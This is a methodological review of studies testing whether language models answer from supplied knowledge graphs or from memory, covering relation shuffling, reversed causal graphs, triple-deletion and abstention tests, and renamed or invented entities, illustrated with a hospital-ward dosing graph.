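Okonkwo and Arpinar (2026), in *Do LLMs actually use relations in a KG?*, tested relation labels in graph-based dialogue, where a system gives the model a triple and the model continues a conversation. Each model got three versions of the same fact:

- The intact version links Iron Man to Robert Downey Jr. by "starred_actor".
- The shuffled version links them by a wrong relation, such as "written_by".
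- The entities-only version lists the two names with no relation.

The conversations came from OpenDialKG, which supplied 3,216 turns about films, books, sports and music, and WoW-KG, which supplied 778 turns. The researchers built WoW-KG by adding Wikidata triples to an existing set of conversations. They tested six models from 2024: a larger and a smaller version of each of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

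To measure how much a reply changed, they used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order. They then compared the effect of a wrong relation with the effect of having none:

change from shuffling = 1 − ROUGE-L(intact reply, shuffled reply)

change from removal = 1 − ROUGE-L(intact reply, entities-only reply)

ratio = change from shuffling / change from removal

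| Model | OpenDialKG | WoW-KG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.932 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.978 | 0.922 |

Okonkwo and Arpinar take a ratio near 1 to mean that the correct relation added almost nothing to the two names, but a model that uses the labels can also produce this ratio. Suppose a model writes about Downey's acting when the label is "starred_actor", calls him the writer when it is "written_by", and writes about something else when there is no label. Replacing the label and removing it both change the reply a lot, perhaps by 0.8 each, so the ratio is 1. A model that ignores labels might vary its wording slightly each time, with changes of 0.1 and 0.1, and its ratio is also 1. The absolute changes would distinguish the two models. Running the intact version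 twice would also help, by showing how much replies vary by chance.

The individual replies are better evidence. In one intact triple, the genre of the novel *Blood Promise* was young-adult fiction, and in the shuffled version, young-adult fiction was one of its actors. The model gave the same reply to both, word for word, and included the author's name, which neither triple contained. The researchers also changed "written_by" to "sport played" in a triple linking the film *The Apostle* to Robert Duvall. The model then dropped the film and talked about Duvall's baseball-related roles. The label clearly affected this reply, but the altered triple makes no sense, so it is hard to say what reply would have followed the graph. A tester who wants a graph answer should choose wrong labels that still make a meaningful statement, as "written_by" does for Iron Man.

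Three people also compared GPT-4o's replies on 100 turns without knowing which was which. They preferred the reply to the intact triple 53 per cent of the time and the reply to the shuffled one 8 per cent. This suggests the labels made a visible difference in many turns, though in 58 per cent of cases the raters couldn't tell which reply came from the corrupted triple. When the word-overlap measure found no change, raters missed the corruption 95 per cent of the time, but this adds little because the two replies had the same words in the same order.

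Okonkwo and Arpinar argue that larger models do worse because they remember more about the entities. The ratio is higher for the larger model in five of the six pairs and slightly lower for Qwen on WoW-KG, but the ratio's meaning is doubtful. The correlation they offer as evidence is also very weak, at −0.11 on OpenDialKG and −0.07 on WoW-KG.

None of this is leakage in the sense used here, because the prompt doesn't forbid adding to the supplied knowledge. It calls the model "a knowledgeable conversational assistant" and asks it to use that knowledge to continue naturally. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane, 2025) likewise reports that models in this kind of dialogue often rely on internal knowledge even when the system has retrieved exactly the right graph.

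### Causal graphs with familiar names

In a causal graph, the entities are variables, such as a patient's blood pressure, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. No chain of arrows leads back to where it started. Because every link means "causes", a tester can't swap relation labels and has to add, remove or reverse arrows instead. Models learn a great deal in training about what usually causes what, so they should have a strong tendency to answer from memory rather than from the supplied graph.

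In *CausalGraph2LLM*, Sheth, Fatemi and Fritz (2024) ran an early test on models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among other things, they asked for a variable's direct causes (its "parents"), its direct effects (its "children"), and the variables with no cause in the graph. Their instruction to "answer using this causal graph only" is the closest in this line of work to telling the model to use no outside knowledge.

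The experiment used two well-known graphs. Insurance covers car insurance risks and has 27 variables and 52 arrows. Alarm covers the monitoring of intensive-care patients and has 37 variables and 46 arrows. Each graph had one version with meaningful names and another with random identifiers. The arrows were the same in both versions, so a model that used only the graph should have done about equally well on each.

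Meaningful names improved performance across the models. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from training. This is plausible, because most arrows in these graphs agree with common sense, so a model could guess many of them. Ordinary words may also be easier to keep track of than random identifiers in a list of 52 arrows.

The extra links are stronger evidence of leakage. When GPT-4 listed the direct effects of variables in the Insurance graph, it wrongly included more variables if the names were meaningful. The researchers attribute this to the model assuming causal links that the graph didn't contain. For example, suppose a graph has an arrow from smoking to lung cancer and includes heart disease, but doesn't connect it to smoking. A model that lists heart disease as an effect of smoking has stated a true fact but broken the instruction. Some of GPT-4's errors must have another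 source, though, because it also tended to claim too many effects on artificial graphs whose variables were only numbers, where it had no outside knowledge to draw on. Only the increase over that baseline is a sign of leakage.

Sheth and colleagues also reversed all the arrows, so that a graph with meaningful names contradicts what the model learned in training. Most F1 scores fell. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrongly added items. For direct causes in the Insurance graph, GPT-3.5 dropped from 0.39 to 0.10 and GPT-4 from 0.75 to 0.58. But GPT-4 improved at listing direct effects, from 0.88 to 0.96 on Insurance and from 0.77 to 0.86 on Alarm.

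That improvement suggests a flaw in the comparison. Reversing the arrows turns every cause into an effect, so a question about effects in the reversed graph has the same answer as a question about causes in the original. The model is therefore answering a different question in each version, and one may be easier. The baseline also had neutral names, so the names and the arrows changed together. A fairer test would use the reversed graph both times, once with meaningful names and once with neutral ones. The table of results also includes an F1 score of −0.01, which is impossible, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

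The format of the graph mattered far more than any of this. On artificial graphs, GPT-4 averaged 0.81 when the graph was given as GraphML, a markup format that lists each arrow, and 0.14 when it was given as a matrix of ones and zeros. A tester should check that the model can read the format before attributing an error to memory.

### One supplied link against what the model knows

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) supplied a single causal link and asked a yes-or-no question that needed that link and at least one more. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The link could reinforce or contradict what the model knew, add something new, or be irrelevant to the question. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on 160 worked examples.

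| Supplied link | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | GPT-4o after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces memory | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds to memory | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts memory | Heavy rain expands deserts. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
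| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, with GPT-5 near 100% | Higher than GPT-4o without it |

GPT-4o still did poorly on contradictory links when asked to reason step by step. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, showed similar trends, except that extra training made it worse when the link was irrelevant.

GPT-5's results are striking, but they don't measure leakage. In the vegetables example, the model is given the link from rain to vegetables and has to recall that vegetables are healthy. The standard prompt ends with "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context." Under a no-outside-knowledge instruction, the model should abstain because nothing supplied connects vegetables to health, but this study would count that as a failure.

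Some of the wrong answers may also come from models rejecting the second link. A model could reason from the premise that rain expands deserts but still reject the claim that bigger deserts mean more cactus growth. Even so, accuracy was far lower with a contradictory link than with a reinforcing one, and Yamin and colleagues describe the replies as alternating between stored facts and supplied ones.

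The researchers then trained small models from scratch on an invented graph, so that they knew exactly what each model had learned. They trained these models further on questions that supplied one changed triple. The models quickly learned to repeat whatever entity appeared in that triple, so they scored well when that entity was the answer but never when the triple was irrelevant. In a test that only replaced answer entities, such a model would appear to follow the supplied graph perfectly, although it has learned nothing about how the facts connect.

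### Familiar causes in stories

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) puts the causal links into short stories. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her unusually happy, which sharpens her thinking. The model has to say whether the stressful job led to happiness in the story. The correct answer is yes, even though stressful jobs don't usually make people happy.

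For a more realistic version, the researchers took chains of causes from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims extracted from the web. They turned each chain into text either by having GPT-4o write the sentences or by joining sentences from the original sources. They also asked the model, without the story, whether each cause would typically have that effect. This closed-book test let them separately score the relations that conflicted with the model's memory, which made up about 5 per cent of the total.

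The researchers compared three ways of getting an answer: a direct question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to arrange all the events into a single causal chain. For the third, they took the answer from the order of events in the chain and did not ask the model again.

| Story text | Link and memory | Direct question | Step by step | Extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | Agree | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
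| Written by GPT-4o | Conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web | Agree | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web | Conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

So the model could usually recover the chain from the text, but it often answered a direct question as if the text weren't there. In a separate experiment with stories told backwards, effects first, answering from the extracted chain again worked much better than asking directly. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the model both the story and its own chain and asked again, so having the right graph in the prompt was not enough to make the model use it.

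The size of the gain may be misleading. The request for a chain listed all the events and required a single line containing every one of them. In such a line each event is a cause of everything after it, so the model could not answer that two events were unrelated. A direct question allowed that mistake, which a model relying on memory tends to make when a link looks odd. This may partly explain why extraction helped little with stories in which one event had several effects or causes, since those stories don't fit on a single line.

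### A test in which content hardly mattered

Other recent results look much better for the models. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models on a "collider", a very small causal graph in which two independent causes lead to the same effect. They asked 11 questions about it, such as how likely the effect is when only one cause is present, each to be answered with a number from 0 to 100. The variables had either meaningful names from economics, sociology or the weather, or random ten-character strings as names. They also ran versions with irrelevant sentences added and versions that asked for step-by-step reasoning, for eight conditions in all.

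The prompts gave no base rates, so no single number was correct. The researchers instead looked for the simple formula that best fitted each model's answers:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*₁)^C₁ × (1 − *m*₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the two causes. *b* is the probability of the effect when both causes are absent, so it reflects any influence the model attributes to causes outside the graph. For example, if *b* is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the effect has a probability of 0.1 when neither cause is present and 0.82 when one is. A model that assumed there were no causes outside the graph would have a *b* near 0.

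By this measure, most models relied on the stated causes more than the 48 students who had answered the same questions in an earlier study. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, including those with meaningless names. Smaller and older models were much more sensitive to the content, and reasoning step by step made many of them more consistent. The prompts did not specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model with a high *b* was not violating any instruction.

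### Models, task or instruction

The studies differ in several ways, so it isn't obvious why Dettki and colleagues found so little effect of content when the others found so much.

| Study | Did any supplied link contradict memory? | What the prompt asked about outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Okonkwo and Arpinar | Yes, when shuffled | To use the supplied knowledge, with no ban on adding more |
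| Sheth and colleagues | Yes, when reversed | To use the graph only |
| Yamin and colleagues, counterfactuals | Yes, in one of four scenarios | To extrapolate freely (standard prompt) |
| Yamin and colleagues, stories | Yes, in part of the data | To answer according to the story, with no ban |
| Dettki and colleagues | Not by design | Left open |

Some of the difference comes from the model. Dettki and colleagues gave all their models the same questions, and some were far more consistent than others. *UniRel* (2025) found a similar contrast between two small models that had to pick out the relevant part of a graph. When random identifiers replaced the names of entities and relations, the score for the chosen part fell by 37 per cent for Qwen-3B but only 4 per cent for Llama-3B. Using a newer model doesn't always solve the problem, though. GPT-5 is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and still did no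 better than guessing on contradictory links.

The task probably matters more. The collider study compares familiar names with meaningless ones and doesn't deliberately make arrows contradict what the model has learned. A model can pass by treating "high interest rates" and a random string alike, without having to accept a link it would otherwise reject. The large drops in the other causal studies mostly came from such links, and the collider results don't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would do well on them too.

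Of these studies, only Sheth and colleagues told models to use nothing but the graph, and GPT-4 still added links. They did not run the same test without that instruction, so it may have reduced the number of added links or had no effect. *OMNIA* (2026) offers some evidence that wording can help, at least when a model only has to copy out an unlikely link, which is much easier than reasoning from one. A model asked to turn 500 triples into sentences changed the meaning of about 8 per cent of them, but it changed none when told to write each triple as it stood, valid or not. None of these studies gave the same model the same contradictory links with and without a ban on outside knowledge.

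## Removing the answer to see whether the model says the graph is silent

An altered graph always contains an answer, even if it is a strange one. A model could pass every test on altered graphs by using the answer given, yet still answer from memory when the graph has none. To check for this, the tester deletes the answer from the graph, asks the same question and sees whether the model abstains.

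### Running the deletion test

Suppose the model answers 4 g in the closed-book test and 3 g with the full ward graph, so it can read the triple that sets the limit. The tester then deletes that triple:

```
(ibuprofen, maximum daily dose on this ward, 1.2 g)
(co-codamol, contains, paracetamol)
(Anna Hale, married to, Tom Hale)
```

The question is still "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol on this ward?" As before, a model that follows the instruction abstains, 4 g is an answer from memory, and anything else, such as ibuprofen's 1.2 g, is a wrong guess. A reply such as "The graph gives no limit, but the usual maximum for adults is 4 g" abstains but also answers from memory. Such replies should be counted separately because they break the instruction but at least warn the nurse that the figure isn't the ward's.

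Deleting one triple is not always enough. If the graph also contained the two triples below, the model could multiply them and correctly answer 3 g:

```
(paracetamol, maximum single dose on this ward, 1 g)
(paracetamol, maximum doses per day on this ward, 3)
```

The tester has to delete at least one of these as well. A program that searches for paths from paracetamol to "3 g" would miss this route because "3 g" no longer appears in the graph, so a person should read what is left. The tester can also replace the drug names with codes. If the model still answers 3 g, the graph probably still implies it.

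The choice of which triples to delete matters a great deal. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 question-answering systems on 1,050 questions, deleting up to about 30 per cent of each question's graph in several ways. Deleting the triples nearest the answer cut F1 by 10 to 21 points out of 100, while random deletion cut it by only 2 to 12. Random deletion therefore probably leaves many questions answerable.

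These scores don't measure whether a model keeps to the graph, because a model that correctly abstains gets no points. Qwen2.5-14B still scored 73 without the triples nearest the answer, but it could have used either the remaining triples or its memory.

### What the conflict test misses

A model may take the instruction to mean that it should use the graph first and its memory second. The table shows why a test that only alters facts cannot detect this habit. In this example, the altered graph gives the limit as 3 g.

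| How the model behaves | Altered graph | Silent graph |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the graph | 3 g | Abstains |
| Uses the graph first, then memory | 3 g | 4 g |
| Corrects figures that look wrong, but adds none | 4 g | Abstains |
| Uses memory throughout | 4 g | 4 g |

Nothing in the prompt contradicts 4 g when the graph is silent. The answer is also true for adults in general and looks helpful, so a user is unlikely to complain about it. The third row shows why the deletion test cannot replace the conflict test.

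The tester should check the prompt before counting 4 g as leakage, since some systems, including Think-on-Graph, explicitly let the model answer from memory when the search fails. Deleting a cited triple can also test the citation, because an answer that stays the same may not have depended on that triple.

### Two errors that belong together

A model can answer when the graph is silent, or abstain when the graph contains the answer. Each error needs its own rate:

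unsupported-answer rate = answers given on silent graphs / all silent graphs

needless-abstention rate = abstentions on intact graphs / all intact graphs

Unsupported answers include wrong guesses as well as answers from memory, so the unsupported-answer rate is at least as high as the leakage rate on the same graphs. A model that always abstains scores zero on both rates but is useless, because it also abstains whenever the graph does contain the answer, giving it a needless-abstention rate of 100 per cent.

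A single accuracy score for graphs with the answer removed and intact graphs hides whether a model abstains too often or too rarely. With 100 graphs of each kind, a model that always abstains scores 50 per cent, and so does a model that answers correctly from every intact graph but never abstains. If 160 of the 200 graphs had the answer removed, the model that always abstains would score 80 per cent.

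*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports abstention rates for both situations. In its main set-up, Llama-4-Scout had to answer with entities from the supplied graph or reply "unknown".

| Test questions | Abstained when the answer was missing | Abstained when the answer was present |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 39.1% | 3.6% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 55.4% | 11.2% |
| PUGG (in Polish) | 39.6% | 1.0% |

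The model rarely abstained when the graph contained the answer, but it gave an unsupported answer to 45 to 61 per cent of the questions whose answer was missing. All these answers were wrong, because the software let the model name only entities in the graph. The correct entity wasn't there, so the model couldn't give it from memory.

The answers in these figures are missing because searches failed to find them, not because they were deliberately deleted. The two columns therefore cover different questions, and the questions with missing answers may well be harder. An answer also counts as present if the entity appears anywhere in the graph, even if the triples don't show that it answers the question, so some of the abstentions in the right-hand column may have been justified.

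### Causal graphs from posts with no evidence

In *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to a deletion test on two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and on the much smaller Mistral-7B. Instead of receiving a graph, the models had to produce a causal graph from social media posts.

The main experiment used posts about Hurricanes Irma and Harvey. The prompt listed the variables to use, and the researchers compared the results with graphs based on official reports about each storm. They then repeated the task with external search switched off, using only posts that an existing dataset had labelled as uninformative (677 for Irma and 799 for Harvey). If those posts contained nothing about the disaster, the correct output was an empty graph.

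Without relevant posts, GPT-5.5 still reached an F1 score of 0.58 for Irma and 0.41 for Harvey, compared with 0.71 and 0.66 with them. Grok 4.3 scored 0.54 for Irma and refused to produce a graph for Harvey. Mistral-7B scored 0.34 and 0.35.

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's items that are in the reference graph, with recall, the share of the reference graph's items that the model found:

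F1 = 2 × matching items / (items in the model's graph + items in the reference graph)

In this study the items are variables and links together. The published averages for Irma fit a reference graph with 8 variables and about 12 links. On average GPT-5.5 produced about 4.8 of the variables and 3.4 of the links, with no wrong ones, which gives

F1 = 2 × (4.8 + 3.4) / (8.2 + 20) = 0.58

More than half of the matches were variables, whose names the prompt had supplied. For links alone, GPT-5.5's F1, calculated from average precision and recall, is about 0.44 for Irma and 0.20 for Harvey, compared with 0.53 and 0.47 with relevant posts. The headline scores therefore overstate how complete the model's memory was.

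For Irma, GPT-5.5's precision was 100 per cent without relevant posts, meaning that every link it produced was in the reference graph, but only 64 per cent with them. Without the posts, the model seems to have produced a few links that are safe to assume for any hurricane, or that came from its training data about Irma. In ordinary use, its answer would look cautious and accurate.

F1 is also an awkward measure of leakage, because a link recalled from memory raises the score if it is true and lowers it if it is false, though it is unsupported either way. Counting the links each model produced would have been simpler.

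Whether GPT-5.5 disobeyed depends on the prompt, which only loosely banned outside knowledge. It instructed models without a search function to "rely solely on the provided posts", but also requested relations that were "reasonably implied". It named the type of disaster, didn't mention general knowledge, and gave no instruction for posts that contained no causal relations. A model might interpret "reasonably implied" broadly enough to include the obvious link between flooding and damage, although posts about other subjects don't imply it.

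The experiment is therefore good evidence that a recent model can fill a gap from memory under a loose instruction. It doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would fill gaps this way if the prompt banned outside knowledge and gave it the option to abstain. The result also depends on the dataset's labels, since a stray post about a flooded road would have supported a link.

One refusal is not enough to conclude that Grok leaks less. Jeong and colleagues attribute the refusal to a stricter standard of evidence, but for Irma, Grok found 25 per cent of the reference links without relevant posts, close to GPT-5.5's 28 per cent, and some of its other links were wrong.

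### Graphs that still imply the missing fact

A model that abstains whenever the exact triple is missing would do well in a deletion test, but it would miss answers that follow from other triples. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem in their EACL paper *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*. They deleted the triple that directly answered each question and kept a path of other triples that implied the answer. For example, a graph might lack the triple naming Jaxon as Justin Bieber's brother but still show that the two have the same parent.

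The test covered six graph-based systems running on older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In most cases, scores fell noticeably when the direct triple was missing. But about 70 per cent of the failures occurred because the search had not found a suitable path, so the model never received the evidence it needed. In the rest, the model received a suitable path and still answered wrongly. When asked for Ian Holm's spouse, for example, one system received the triple that named Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage".

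The benchmark also shows how a question with several answers can hide a deletion. If a person has three brothers and the tester deletes one from the graph, the model can still score by naming another. The researchers separately tested Generate-on-Graph, a system that asks the model to fill gaps in the graph from memory, on a set of family relationships with numbers in place of names. Deleting triples barely changed the share of questions with at least one correct answer, which went from 60 to 58 per cent. But among the questions counted as correct, the share where the system gave the answer whose triple was missing fell from 96 to 28 per cent.

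The remaining paths may not always imply the answer. The researchers used a program to find patterns in each graph, and accepted those that held in as few as 30 per cent of the cases where their conditions were met. In one of their examples, they infer that the budget of the film *Annie Hall* was in US dollars because the film is American, the United States contains New York, and New York's economic output is measured in dollars. This is a sensible guess, but an American film could have a budget in another currency. Even the Bieber example needs the extra fact that Jaxon is male.

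To check that the questions could be answered, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant paths and the rules for using them, and it answered 90 to 94 per cent of the questions correctly. An ordinary prompt doesn't include those rules, so a model that abstained on the *Annie Hall* question under a strict instruction would be right. A tester should count abstention as an error only if the answer follows from the meaning of the relations, as it does when the graph says Anna is married to Tom and the question asks who Tom is married to.

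### Earlier tests with passages

The largest of these tests to explicitly ban outside knowledge used passages instead of graphs. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) took questions from ten existing datasets and had a language model rewrite the accompanying passages to remove the answer. Human checkers agreed on more than 98 per cent of the roughly 2,400 resulting cases. The prompt told models to answer "using only the information provided in the context" and to reply "unknown" if the information wasn't there.

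All 18 models, the newest from 2024, scored 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original passages. Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8 to 7.4 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but even then the best model abstained correctly only 71.8 per cent of the time.

Not all of these errors are leakage. In one example, the passage gives figures for how people in Dallas travelled to work in 2015, and the question asks whether carpooling or public transport was more common in 2009. A model that answers "carpooling" is more likely to have used the wrong year's figures than to have remembered the right ones. FaithEval's accuracy score doesn't distinguish answers from memory from wrong guesses, so a deletion test should count them separately.

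Ming and colleagues also found that an instruction meant for problem cases can lower accuracy on ordinary questions. For a related task with contradictory passages, they told models to answer "conflict" if the passages disagreed. When they added this instruction to normal passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90 to 85 per cent and GPT-4o's from 85 to 83. They don't report the same comparison for the "unknown" instruction, but it could plausibly cause needless abstentions in the same way.

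*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each question's retrieved text contained enough information for an answer, rather than deleting answers from the text. Gemini's judgements matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 test cases. The study then sorted the models' replies into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Leading models answered correctly 35 to 62 per cent of the time even when the text was insufficient.

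The researchers wanted models to combine the text with their own knowledge, so this is not a leakage rate. Some correct answers also had other explanations. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, for instance, and the labels were sometimes wrong. A deletion test should therefore ask for a name or number that is hard to guess.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 per cent without the text to 52 per cent with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. Part of this drop was desirable, since the text often contained the answer. But if irrelevant text also makes models more likely to answer, a test with an empty prompt, like the one in Neo4j's lesson, will make a system look safer than it is. The graph with the answer removed should contain about as many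 triples as the real one, including some about the entity in the question.

### When a missing triple means "no"

A test that counts abstention as compliance when the graph lacks the answer relies on an open-world reading, in which a missing triple means only that nobody recorded the fact. Under a closed-world reading, the graph is complete, so anything missing from it is false.

Zhou and colleagues describe a position between the two, called the partial completeness assumption, when explaining how their program judges patterns. Under this assumption, a graph that lists at least one value of a relation for an entity lists them all, but if it lists none, the entity may or may not have any.

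Suppose Anna Hale's record contains (Anna Hale, allergic to, penicillin), while Tom Hale's has no triple about allergies. The right answer to a question about latex depends on the reading:

| Reading | Is Anna allergic to latex? | Is Tom allergic to latex? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world | No | No |
| Open world | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Partial completeness | No | Not recorded |

A wrong "no" about Tom's allergies could be dangerous, because a nurse might never have asked him about them. But if the pharmacist keeps the ward's list of stocked drugs complete, "not recorded" would be an annoying reply to a question about a drug missing from that list. Using one rule for missing entries across the whole graph will often be wrong for some of its relations.

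The instruction should therefore specify which relations are complete. For the ward, it could specify that the stock list is complete, so an unlisted drug is not in stock. It could also specify that the allergy list may be incomplete, so the model must report an unlisted allergy as not recorded. The graph can also include an explicit negative, such as (Tom Hale, known allergies, none), so that the model doesn't have to interpret a gap.

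The tester has to score replies by the same rule. If aspirin isn't on a stock list that the instruction describes as complete, a model asked whether the ward stocks aspirin should answer "no", and the tester should count "the graph does not say" as a needless abstention.

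## Using invented or renamed entities

Altering or deleting a triple shows what a model does when it has memorized a competing answer. A tester can also use facts the model could not have memorized, by inventing entities, renaming real ones, or choosing facts newer than the model's training data. If the model then answers correctly, it must have used the graph or guessed.

### Renaming the ward's graph

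With codes in place of names, the ward's graph becomes:

```
(D17, maximum daily dose on this ward, 3 g)
(D18, maximum daily dose on this ward, 1.2 g)
(D22, contains, D17)
(P3, married to, P4)
```

With the drug renamed, the question becomes "What is the maximum daily dose of D17 on this ward?" The relation words and quantities stay the same, so the model can still read the graph, but it has learned nothing from training about a drug called D17.

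As with altered graphs, links to familiar names can reveal an entity's identity. If co-codamol kept its name, the third triple would show that D17 is either paracetamol or codeine. So can descriptions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about "the 44th President of the world's most powerful country", which identifies Barack Obama without naming him. In the ward's graph, (D17, overdose treated with, acetylcysteine) would identify paracetamol to anyone with medical training. The closed-book test is still useful, because a model that can answer the renamed question without the graph has either found a clue or guessed correctly.

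Invented names read more naturally than codes, but they must suit their entities and be consistent with each other. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching sets of documents from Wikidata triples, one with real names and one with invented names. Each invented name suited its entity's type, such as a person or a city. Related names also stayed consistent, so when Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Without the documents, models scored an F1 of about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on the same questions with invented ones.

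Suppose the graph renames paracetamol to D17, and the model answers that D17 has a limit of 3 g, as the graph states. The model can evidently find and read the triple, but it had no memory of D17 to set aside. A model that relied on its memory whenever it had one would also answer 3 g here, but it would answer 4 g if the graph called the drug paracetamol. A model can therefore score perfectly on renamed graphs and still have a high leakage rate on graphs that use real names.

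Renaming is more useful as a control for a conflict test, as it was for the swapped relation labels. Suppose a model gives the graph's answer on 70 of 100 altered graphs with real names, and on 95 of the same graphs when codes replace the names. The five failures with codes are probably reading errors, while the 25-point difference comes from the familiar names. Sheikhi and colleagues also anonymised entities in their work on graph-based dialogue.

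Renaming is less useful when the graph doesn't contain the answer, because the model has no remembered answer to give. The evidence is mixed on whether models abstain more readily when entities are unfamiliar. *MemoReason* paired 1,200 questions about real subjects with versions about invented ones, and some questions asked for information the document didn't contain. On the unanswerable questions that involved reasoning, four of the nine models did better with invented entities and five did worse.

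### A public medical graph and an invented one

*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) compared a graph of public medical facts with an invented one. Both authors work for the company that makes samyama-graph, the graph database they tested.

The first experiment used PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, to help four models answer MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4.1 wrote the database queries for all four models and had up to two attempts to correct a failed query. The answering model then received the results. The second experiment repeated the procedure with a graph of fictional drugs and diseases and questions that could be answered from it.

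The graph in the third experiment combined 24 textbook facts with 80 invented facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the mixed graph, it covers only the invented facts.

| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, with graph | Invented graph withheld | Invented graph supplied | Mixed graph withheld | Mixed graph supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 | 22.5 | 100 |
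| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 | 25.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 | 32.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 | 31.2 | 100 |

The public graph made no clear difference. A simpler method, which supplied triples about entities similar to those in the question, changed the scores by −3.4 to +0.7 points. The invented graph raised every model from roughly chance (25 per cent with four options) to nearly 100 per cent. On the textbook facts in the mixed graph, all four models scored 100 per cent with or without the graph.

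Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when it supplies something the model doesn't already know. The results fit this, but the questions also differed between the public and invented graphs, though Mandarapu and Kunkunuru write that only the novelty of the facts did. MedQA often describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or treatment, which may take more than a triple to answer. The questions on the invented graph were simple lookups. MedQA scores might therefore have stayed flat even if the models had known less.

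The mixed graph is a fairer comparison because both kinds of question were lookups. But the researchers chose textbook facts that the models reliably knew, so the scores could not go any higher.

They also ran the mixed questions without a language model. A pre-written query fetched the fact from the database and matched it to one of the options, and this answered every question correctly. So the questions tested whether a system could find a fact and required little reasoning. In a further test with 40 invented facts, supplying the source passage as ordinary text also gave 100 per cent accuracy, so the models needed the missing fact but didn't need to get it from a graph.

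Even GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, almost always read the retrieved facts correctly. If it failed a similarly simple lookup in a leakage test that used an altered graph with real names, poor reading would be an unlikely explanation. The study compares answers with and without a graph, so it can't show whether the models would ignore what they know if told to.

### Facts newer than the model

Recent facts avoid the need for artificial names, but models may still answer correctly without the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 drugs that the US regulator approved in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. They asked the models which drug treats a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong options. Without a graph, the models still answered about 84 per cent of the questions correctly.

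The researchers attribute this to the drugs' names. Many had endings that hint at what a drug does, as "-olol" does. "-drostat" pointed to high blood pressure, "-penem" to a urinary infection and "-trelvir" to COVID. A drug with copper in its name pointed to Menkes disease, a disorder of how the body handles copper. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, for a rare blood cancer, which the models chose in only 1 of 12 attempts.

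Names may not fully explain the models' answers. The models matched tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome about 83 per cent of the time, although the name gives little hint of the disease. Drugs usually appear in trial registers and research papers years before approval, so the models' training data may have included this one. The models could also have ruled out options whose names suggested other conditions. A tester could isolate the effect of a name's ending by inventing a drug called "feldrostat" and checking whether models still choose it for high blood pressure.

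A model may be able to recall a fact officially announced after its training cutoff, if the fact was already public, or to infer it. Replacing the drugs' names with codes would prevent both recall and inference, as long as the rest of the question didn't identify the drugs.

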